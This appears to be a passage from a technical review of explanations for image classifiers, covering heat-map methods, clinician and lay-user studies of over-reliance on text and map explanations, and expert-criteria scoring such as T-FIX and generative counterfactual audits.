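where α_k is the gradient of the score for class c with respect to channel k, averaged over the grid. A program then stretches the result to the size of the picture. The class affects the map only through the weights α_k, so two classes that draw on the same channels in similar proportions get similar maps. The grid is also coarse. In the chest X-ray study described below, it had 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image.

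Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much the maps overlap. For each correctly classified picture, they made one map for the network's top class and another for its second choice. They kept the hottest 5% of pixels in each map and computed the share that the two had in common. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%, which is a lenient standard. They tested five established methods related to Grad-CAM, along with their own method, CASE. On ImageNet, the results were as follows:

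| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Even the good results for DenseNet depended on which layer the activations came from. When Williamson and colleagues took them from the normalisation layer near the network's output instead of the last convolutional layer, four of the five established methods failed on DenseNet too.

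They conclude that many popular methods produce nearly identical maps whatever the class. This claim is a little stronger than the test supports, since a method can fail with an overlap of 60%. Overlap is also not always a fault. Suppose a classifier's top two choices for a photograph are the western grebe and Clark's grebe. If it tells them apart by where the black cap ends, the evidence for both is in the same few pixels. Two accurate maps would then look the same, and only words such as "cap extends below the eye" could express the difference.

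CASE is meant to isolate what is distinctive about a class. It takes the gradient for that class and removes the part shared with the three classes the network most often confuses with it. But the distinctive pixels are not always the most influential ones. Blanking out the hottest 5% of pixels in CASE's maps lowered VGG-19's confidence by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for LayerCAM's maps.

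### What an expert can and cannot find out by reading

Text would pass Williamson and colleagues' test too easily. For example, Hendricks and colleagues' generator described a cliff swallow as having the colours of a painted bunting. The description depended on the class, as an explanation should, but it did not match the photograph.

Some kinds of text would do much worse than attribution maps on the weight-randomisation test. Suppose a language model receives a picture and the classifier's label, and writes a reason for the label. If we replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, or the whole classifier with a coin toss, the language model would write the same sort of reason whenever the label happened to be the same. By the standard that Adebayo and colleagues applied to maps, this text is worthless as evidence about the classifier, though what it says about the skin condition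 or bird in the picture may still be correct.

Readable text helps an expert find errors about the domain, but a sentence without such errors can still be unfaithful to the classifier, and discovering that takes experiments. Even when the expert finds an error, its source is uncertain. A birder will reject "because it is on the water" as a reason, but can't tell from the sentence whether the classifier relied on the lake or the text generator made the reason up.

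### Chest X-rays with text, maps or both

Text that is easy to check is only useful if people check it. A common failure is over-reliance, or accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied how text and maps affect over-reliance among 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose this group because its members knew enough to disagree with the system but not so much that they would ignore it.

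Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, the system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia or atelectasis, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. There were four conditions, with 20 X-rays each:

- the advice alone
- the advice and a Grad-CAM map
- the advice and a textual explanation
- the advice, a map and a textual explanation

Kayser and colleagues told participants to expect a different AI model in each condition, but the same classifier produced all the advice. They selected the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. A text generator trained on MIMIC-NLE, the dataset of explanations taken from radiology reports, wrote the textual explanations. To encourage effort, they paid the best-performing 20% of participants double.

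Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but Kayser and colleagues found differences when they analysed right and wrong advice separately. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants with text alone also accepted the advice more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

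These effects are modest. With 70% accuracy, about six of the 20 suggestions in each condition were wrong, so a difference of 7.3 points means roughly one extra mistake for every two participants. The p-values are only just below 0.05, and some of the study's effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The direction is plausible, but this study alone does not establish the size of the effect.

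Participants nevertheless liked the text best. They gave it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, ahead of text with a map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and a map alone (3.11). They also estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Text scored highest on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including how transparent the system's diagnostic process seemed. People who prefer an explanation, or feel that it has made the system transparent, may therefore be worse at noticing its mistakes.

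### When the explanation is right and the advice is wrong

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate, on a seven-point scale, how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be good in this sense even when the advice is wrong. If the system wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), the text may still describe a shadow that really is there and that would be relevant to a haemorrhage. The rating covers what this reference calls image accuracy and domain correctness, and Kayser and colleagues are explicit that it does not measure faithfulness. Splitting the explanations at the median rating gives four kinds:

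| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | revealing | misleading |
| Advice right | confusing | convincing |

An explanation helps when its quality matches the quality of the advice. A revealing explanation contains errors that make readers doubt bad advice, and a convincing one supports good advice. A misleading explanation gives good evidence for a bad conclusion, while a confusing one makes a good conclusion look doubtful. In this study, well-rated explanations lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system when given a misleading textual explanation than when given no explanation.

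Text with a map did best when the explanation and the advice matched. In that case, accuracy was about 84% with both and 76.5% with text alone, according to the paper's statistical model. Accuracy with both was also 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with a map alone. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the text and the map to judge whether the system was right. A likely reason is that readers need the text to name the finding and may need the map to locate it. If the text mentions an opacity at the base of the right lung, a reader can check whether the map highlights that area. Agreement gives some support to the advice, while highlighting over the left shoulder suggests that something has gone wrong.

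Bad maps also seem to be easier to recognise than bad text. Among participants who correctly rejected the advice, those who had a map alone found it more useful the worse the radiologists had rated it, evidently because an incoherent map served as a warning. There was no such pattern for text, perhaps because a generator trained on radiologists' sentences sounds like a radiologist even when it is wrong. This may also be why text did better than the other formats in the "confusing" cell, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Participants with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps and 5.7 points more than those with both. The bad explanation put them off less, which helped them because the advice was right.

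The advantage of combining text with a map depends on whether the explanation matches the advice. When the two did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with the combination (p = 0.06). A clinician with a new X-ray doesn't know whether they match, and Kayser and colleagues needed three radiologists to find out. The combination also took 43.1 seconds per X-ray, compared with 36.0 for the advice alone.

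### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared people with very different amounts of training. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles after a short tutorial. In the other, 153 primary care physicians saw a wider range of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses.

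Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI support, all of which included the classifier's prediction. One group saw only this prediction and a confidence score, another also got a Grad-CAM map, a third got three similar pictures with the predicted diagnosis, and the last got a textual explanation. Every participant saw 12 pictures and gave two answers for each, one with the AI's support and one without. For the public, the AI was always right on ten pictures and wrong on two.

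The text came from GPT-4V, a general multimodal model, rather than from the classifier. Xu and colleagues sent GPT-4V each picture with the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis, so the text justified a diagnosis that another model had made. The prompt asked for short lists of visible criteria and told GPT-4V to mention only those it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

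The public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's support. The changes for each kind of support, in percentage points, were:

| Support | All pictures | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in every column. The support that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if people followed the AI more closely without getting better at judging it.

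The quality of the text made little difference. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, people with text still gained 11.7 points more than people with maps. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

One example shows how the text misled people. The classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, so a reader who checked a textbook would find support for this explanation. It is harder to judge whether this particular mole is asymmetric enough to count. According to Xu and colleagues, the text rarely invented signs, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Text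 is therefore easier to check for domain correctness than for image accuracy, especially when features are a matter of degree. Checking for a red eye is easier than judging whether a mole's border is irregular enough to suggest melanoma, because almost every mole has a somewhat irregular border.

### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of support they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, because physicians can use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form a diagnosis. That is reasonable, but the physicians' task makes it hard to confirm.

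Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not change it. The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in roughly 80% of cases. At least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore have been reluctance to take any advice.

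The study's other measure has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three cases where the AI was wrong. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would miss all of them about three times out of four, even without seeing the AI's answer. The definition therefore partly accounts for the finding that deferential participants had lower accuracy to begin with. It also partly accounts for the finding that 320 medical students who did the same task were more often deferential than the physicians.

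Text raised the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without any explanation, but the estimated difference of −8.1 points (95% confidence interval −20.7 to +4.4) could easily be due to chance. Text did make the physicians' confidence a much better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without the AI.

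### Showing the advice first

Half the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer from the start. The second half later reconsidered each case with that answer hidden. The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final answers in either group.

Seeing the AI's advice first may have affected who followed it. Among the public, it raised the share who deferred to the AI by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those with text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from lead author Xu's department, presents this as the physicians' weak point. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is only three or four people.

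Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses, while suggestions made after the doctors had formed a hypothesis did little. This is compatible with the recommendation, because early advice probably has more influence, so wrong advice does more harm when it comes early.

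### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment gave a more favourable result for text. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case consisted of a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. They worked either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

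- a single diagnosis, with at most a brief rationale
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning, ending in one diagnosis

The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working alone.

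Spitzer and colleagues credit the format, arguing that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors. Their data on how often radiologists adopted its diagnosis support this only in part:

| GPT-4's output | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 91–94% | 30% |

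The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. The list led to by far the most over-reliance, perhaps because radiologists who see five named options assume nothing else is possible. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list, but no safer than a bare diagnosis. It did better than the bare diagnosis when GPT-4 was right. In those cases, radiologists adopted GPT-4's answer slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%), which suggests they may not have been examining the reasoning closely.

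GPT-4's accuracy also differed between formats. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when judged by the first entry on its list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore got better advice as well as more explanation. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The experiment still does not cleanly separate the effect of the explanation from that of a better diagnosis.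 It also had no group with heat maps, so it does not directly test whether text is easier to check than a map.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears if text mainly makes people follow advice more. Suppose the advice is right in a share a of cases, and adding text raises accuracy by G points in those cases and lowers it by L points in the rest. The overall change is

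a · G − (1 − a) · L

In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public, text did 4.8 points better than the bare prediction when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and 6.5 points worse when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). The AI was right 10/12 of the time (a = 10/12), so the overall difference is 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9 points in favour of text, which matches the table. If people followed a less accurate AI just as closely, text would lose its advantage when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

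The same formula accounts for the lack of an overall difference in the chest X-ray study. The advice in that study was right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), and when it was wrong, people did 7.3 points worse with text alone than with text and a map. A gain of about 3 points when the advice was right would cancel that loss. A study's overall result for text depends heavily on how accurate the experimenters made the advice. More accurate systems will make text look better on average, though people may still accept most of the errors that remain.

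Training matters too, although its effect is less certain than the coverage of Xu and colleagues' study implies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. With the explanation, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. The clinicians in the chest X-ray study had relevant training but were not specialists, and text made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Their accuracy was high enough for bad advice to lower it, unlike that of Xu and colleagues' physicians.

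How the text is produced may be another reason. In the chest X-ray and skin studies, a model wrote the text to support a label that was already fixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step format, the reasoning led up to the diagnosis, and every wrong diagnosis came with wrong reasoning, which Kayser and colleagues would call a revealing explanation rather than a misleading one. That should make errors easier to catch, although the radiologists still adopted 30% of the wrong diagnoses. Text that supports no verdict avoids the problem entirely, as did the word lists that helped lay readers recognise melanoma in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

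All of these experiments scored people on whether they reached the right diagnosis. That measure suits a clinic, but it penalises scepticism that is useful when auditing a classifier. Suppose a system correctly suggests pneumonia and faithfully explains that it relied on a marker that one hospital's staff put on their X-rays. A reader who rejects the advice for that reason gets the case wrong, and the study would count the explanation as "confusing". But the reader has found a shortcut that could cause wrong diagnoses at every other hospital.

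## How is an explanation checked against expert knowledge?

An explanation often names several features, and some can be right while others are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "western grebe", and the accompanying text gives three reasons: the bird has a red eye, it has a pointed yellow bill, and it is on the water. A single mark out of five for the whole text would leave no record of which reasons were good. It is more informative to check one claim at a time:

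1. Split the text into claims that each name one feature, and merge any repeats.
2. Compare each claim with the photograph, and reject those whose feature isn't visible.
3. Compare the remaining claims with what experts accept as evidence for the class, given the other classes it could be confused with.

Suppose the grebe has tucked its bill into its feathers, and the only other class is the Laysan albatross. The claim about the bill fails the second step, even though western grebes have yellow bills. The claim about the water passes the second step but fails the third, because albatrosses also rest on water. Only the claim about the red eye passes both steps.

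The second step checks whether the explanation is accurate about the image. Without it, a text generator could pass by repeating a field guide, and Hendricks and colleagues' cliff swallow with a painted bunting's colours would get full marks. The third step checks domain correctness, but neither step tests faithfulness.

### Why not compare the text with a reference sentence?

An easier check compares the generated text with a sentence a person wrote about the same picture. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the generated text's sequences of one to four words also occur in the person's sentence. METEOR matches single words and also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. CIDEr, which Hendricks and colleagues used for their bird sentences, gives more weight to rare word sequences.

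Suppose the reference is "malignant because the border of the lesion is uneven", and a generator writes the same sentence with "even" as the last word. The meaning is now the opposite, but 8 of the 9 single words still match, as do 7 of the 8 pairs, 6 of the 7 triples and 5 of the 6 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

(8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = (5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

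A sentence ending in "ragged" keeps the meaning and also scores 0.86. "The lesion has a ragged outline, which suggests cancer" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

METEOR would penalise "ragged" less if its dictionary lists the word as a synonym of "uneven", but it would still deduct little for "even". CIDEr might penalise "even" more heavily, since "uneven" is a fairly rare word, but it would penalise "ragged" as well. All three scores also depend on what one person chose to mention, so the generator gets no credit for naming a correct sign that the reference leaves out.

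### Writing the experts' criteria down once

Checking claims one by one is slow if an expert has to read every explanation. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) therefore asked experts to agree once on criteria for a task, then had a language model apply those criteria to any number of explanations. They released T-FIX in November 2025 and later added results from January 2026.

T-FIX covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, two of which use images. In one, a model uses a map of how matter bends the light of distant galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy it is. In the other, a model is given an image from a camera inside a patient during gallbladder surgery and marks where it is safe to operate. Neither task is strictly classification, but the same scoring would work if the model's output were a label.

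Ten experts took part. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which the experts corrected and extended. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but it is easier to spot a wrong criterion than a missing one, so experts working without a draft might have written different criteria.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then acts as the judge. It splits an explanation into claims and discards those that the input doesn't support or that don't bear on the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims survive. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and marks the match:

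- **Complete (1 point):** the claims are specific and fully capture the criterion.
- **Partial (0.5 points):** the claims support the criterion but are vague or lack key details.
- **None (0 points):** the claims are unrelated to the criterion, misread it or contradict it.

In a task about sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), for example, the claim that advanced age is a risk factor got a partial match, because the criterion specifies an age over 65. Each claim takes the best mark among the criteria it relates to, and discarded claims get 0. If s_i is the mark for claim i, the score for an explanation with n claims is

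(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

The three reasons for the grebe would score (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. Deleting the two bad claims would raise the score to 1, because the score measures how much of the text experts would accept, not how much of the relevant evidence the text covers. A model can therefore score well by making only one safe claim.

Here are the results for the image tasks when Havaldar and colleagues simply asked each model for an answer and an explanation:

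| Model | Galaxy maps: expert score | Galaxy maps: squared error (lower is better) | Surgery: expert score | Surgery: overlap with correct regions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.081 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.097 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.035 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
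| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.040 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

On the galaxy maps, the two models with the lowest expert scores made the most accurate estimates. In surgery, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the regions best but had the second-lowest expert score. More elaborate prompts, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expert scores. Newer models have replaced all six, so the weak link between accuracy and acceptable reasons matters more than the individual figures.

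Havaldar and colleagues also looked for this link within each task, and found that most correlations between expert score and accuracy were weak or not significant. With 100 examples per task, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak relationship could still exist.

### Does the automatic judge agree with the experts?

T-FIX does not report how often its judge agrees with an expert. Its accuracy figures come from six of the paper's own authors, machine learning PhD students whom the experts had trained. Two of them reviewed each of 35 explanations, counting borderline results as half right. They found the judge 94% accurate at splitting text into claims, 87% at filtering and grouping them, and 92% at marking them against the criteria. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other about the marks, with a Cohen's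 kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task. The paper says they largely agreed with the judge but gives no figure for the agreement. In one disagreement, the cosmologists rated the claim that red clustering on a galaxy map indicates dense structures as a complete match, while the judge rated it as partial. The surgeons approved of the judge giving no credit for claims about where a region lay on the screen, since screen position is not surgical evidence. They also found that some explanations described tissue that wasn't in the picture.

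The results also depend on which model is the judge. Havaldar and colleagues tried three judges and describe the rankings as largely consistent, but on the galaxy maps each judge ranked a different model first. On the surgical images, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of the six models with GPT-5-mini as the judge and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Counting the features that are specific to the class

An explanation can name visible, relevant features that still don't distinguish the predicted class from the alternatives. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, a study from May 2026, scores this separately. Its judge, another language model, estimates how many of the named features are specific to the predicted class among the candidates. A score of 1 means that none are, 3 means that between about a third and two thirds are, and 5 means that all are.

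The study gave four multimodal models a few labelled pictures from two, three or four classes, such as flowers or breeds of pet, and asked them to classify a new picture. It compared a label alone with four kinds of explanation. The most formal kind was a set of logical axioms that a program could in principle verify.

| Requested explanation | Accuracy | Class-specific features (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
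| None | 93.8% | – |
| Free sentence | 93.6% | 3.69 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 3.62 |
| If-then rules | 92.3% | 3.91 |
| Logical axioms | 90.1% | 3.10 |

Models scored lower when they had to explain their predictions with axioms, but writing a free sentence barely lowered their scores. The study's conclusion that explaining is harder than predicting alone therefore holds only for axioms. Most of the overall drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% with no explanation to 83.0% with axioms. The average for the other three models fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%.

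The average score for class-specific features fell from 3.86 with two classes to 3.40 with four. This makes sense because each added class may share some of the named features. For example, Clark's grebe has the same red eye as the western grebe.

Explanations with more class-specific features also tended to accompany correct labels, with a rank correlation between 0.30 and 0.35 for every format except the axioms. The judge had both the picture and the predicted label. If the label was wrong, the features in the picture were less likely to suit it, and the judge may have marked the explanation down for that reason. The correlation therefore does not establish that the models succeeded because they had found the right features.

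Three researchers checked the judge by scoring 192 explanations themselves. For class-specific features, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was 0.66, and the scores differed by 0.87 points on average. The researchers were not botanists or dog breeders, so this agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric roughly as an educated lay person would. An expert might disagree with both the judge and the researchers about which petal shape is specific to a species.

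### Scores for readers who can't see the picture

Some readers can't carry out the second step, for example because they are blind. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two automatic scores for these readers, tested on questions about pictures.

The first is visual fidelity, called image accuracy in this reference. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answers them using the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

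The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A separate model then estimates the probability P(a) that the remaining text implies each answer a. For the chosen answer a_0, the score is

P(a_0) / Σ_a P(a)

In one example, a model had to tell the time of day from a photograph. It wrongly answered "noon", explaining that the photograph contained a clock and that the shadows put the sun at its highest point. The shadows did not show this, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock. Visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with probability 0.98 and the correct answer, "afternoon", with probability 0.72, while the other two options had probabilities near zero. Contrastiveness was the probability for "noon" divided by the sum of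 all four, or about 0.98 / 1.72 = 0.57.

He and colleagues compared the average scores of explanations for right and wrong answers, using three models and three sets of questions. The gap was 0.11 for visual fidelity, 0.12 for contrastiveness and 0.16 for their product. The best of three older measures, which use only the text, had a gap of 0.10. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o's answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, the product was even slightly higher when the answer was wrong. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to a strict answer key that rejected valid answers.

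The scores still helped participants who couldn't see the picture judge whether a model's answer was right. On one set of questions, showing them the product of the two scores along with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points. These figures exclude cases where participants said they were unsure.

Neither score involves an expert. Contrastiveness relies on what a general language model infers from a text, which is probably adequate for clocks and shadows. For skin lesions, the model would have to identify which signs point to melanoma, and if it got them wrong, the score would look just as precise.

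### When the classifier may know something experts don't

All these checks use existing knowledge as the standard. If a classifier discovered a real sign of disease that no doctor knew about, an explanation naming that sign would get no credit under T-FIX's criteria. An explanation naming a ruler beside the lesion would also get no credit, so the score would not distinguish the two.

In two studies, physicians looked at what changes a classifier's output and wrote the text themselves, rather than rating an existing one. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, studied five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging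 generative AI* (2023).

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. Training rewarded the generator for realistic pictures that stayed close to the original. Earlier versions of the method could also change details that had no effect on the classifier, so they altered the training to discourage this.

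Two dermatologists then compared the pairs without knowing which picture was which or which classifier it came from. They wrote down every difference in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped the notes into a list of standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. Thousands of responses produced a task-level textual explanation that doesn't depend on a ready-made concept bank.

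Dermatologists use many of the differences themselves. Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the number of colours also mattered. Other differences were in the surrounding skin, including hair, skin grooves and an overall pink tint. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats these background features as common signs of melanoma.

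Researchers tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the classifiers again. Pinker pictures got more benign scores from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, which matched the dermatologists' notes. A clinic's lighting or camera settings could therefore affect the diagnosis.

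Explaining why a classifier uses a feature is harder. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes counted towards malignancy in ordinary photographs. It wouldn't explain why hair usually counted towards a benign result in photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying device for skin).

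The dermatologists also said which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma. Scanoma's judgments matched theirs most closely, although other classifiers were more accurate. As with T-FIX, agreement with experts was a poor indicator of accuracy.

### Known signs, confounders and possible discoveries

DeGrave and colleagues' generator could change several things at once. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used one with many separate settings. Their program found the settings that most affected a classifier's output and varied them one at a time. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then described each change and discussed why it might matter. These are some of the results for photographs of the eye:

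| What changed in the picture | Effect on the classifier's output | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens | Cataract more likely | Known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Both are linked to sex and age |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar more likely | Possibly a subtle sign of gland disease, which is more common in people with diabetes |
| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar less likely | The ring comes with age, and the sickest patients had left the screening programme |
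| More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Male more likely | The opposite of earlier findings, perhaps because of who was in the dataset |

An expert who only graded explanations would probably reject the last four, but they call for different responses. The eyeliner is a confounder that developers should deal with before anyone uses the classifier. The panel had extra evidence for this, because thicker eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female. The pale ring gives information about how the clinic collected its patients, not about blood sugar. The eyelid margin might be a discovery.

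The evidence for a discovery is still weak. Lang and colleagues meant to study only classifiers that scored about 80 or more on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but the one for blood sugar scored 70.2. The panel also listed other possible causes of pale eyelids, including make-up and irritants. Lang and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for further research, not as a screening test.

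Both studies are limited to what people notice and can put into words. Lang and colleagues found that experts could not clearly describe or explain some changes that were plain to see in an animation. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, darker skin around the lesion often counted towards malignancy, but the pictures could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or camera settings. It was therefore unclear whether the explanation should be "darker skin" or "a darker photograph".

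### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree on what counts as evidence. DeGrave and colleagues note that redness around a lesion is linked to both melanoma and irritated harmless growths. One dermatologist might accept "because the surrounding skin is red" as an explanation, while another might say it isn't specific enough.

Havaldar and colleagues report that their experts reached a consensus, but with only ten people for seven tasks, the experts had little opportunity to disagree. Users can swap the lists of criteria to score explanations by a particular expert's priorities. This is sensible, but it means that a T-FIX score has to be reported with the name of the list used.

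Experts can also disagree about what is in the picture. One of the surgical criteria relies on a lymph node near the gallbladder, which the surgeons pointed out isn't visible in every case. Some raters are stricter than others. In the May 2026 study, one of the three researchers consistently gave higher marks than the other two.

Averaging hides disagreements between experts. DeGrave and colleagues counted how often a feature came up across both dermatologists. A feature that one of them noted in every pair and the other never noted would get 50%, the same as a feature that both noted in half the pairs. Recording each expert's verdict on each claim avoids this, and shows whether they disagree about what is in the picture or about the domain. A sharper picture might settle a disagreement about what is in it, but one about the domain needs medical evidence, such as biopsy results for lesions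 with and without the redness.

### What to do with each feature

What to do about a feature depends on whether experts recognise it and on whether the classifier uses it:

| | Experts recognise the feature as evidence | Experts do not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses it** | Check that it counts in the right direction | Find out whether it is a shortcut or an unknown sign |
| **Classifier does not use it** | Correct the explanation, and consider whether the classifier should use the feature | Remove the claim, and look for a fault in the text generator |

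Experts can choose the column, but choosing the row takes evidence about the classifier.

An expert needs to know whether a feature counts for or against a diagnosis, because a classifier can use a recognised sign the wrong way round. ModelDerm, one of DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers, treated darker pigmentation as a sign of a benign lesion in dermatoscope photographs, a kind of image it had never trained on. An explanation that mentioned only "pigmentation" would have sounded right to a dermatologist.

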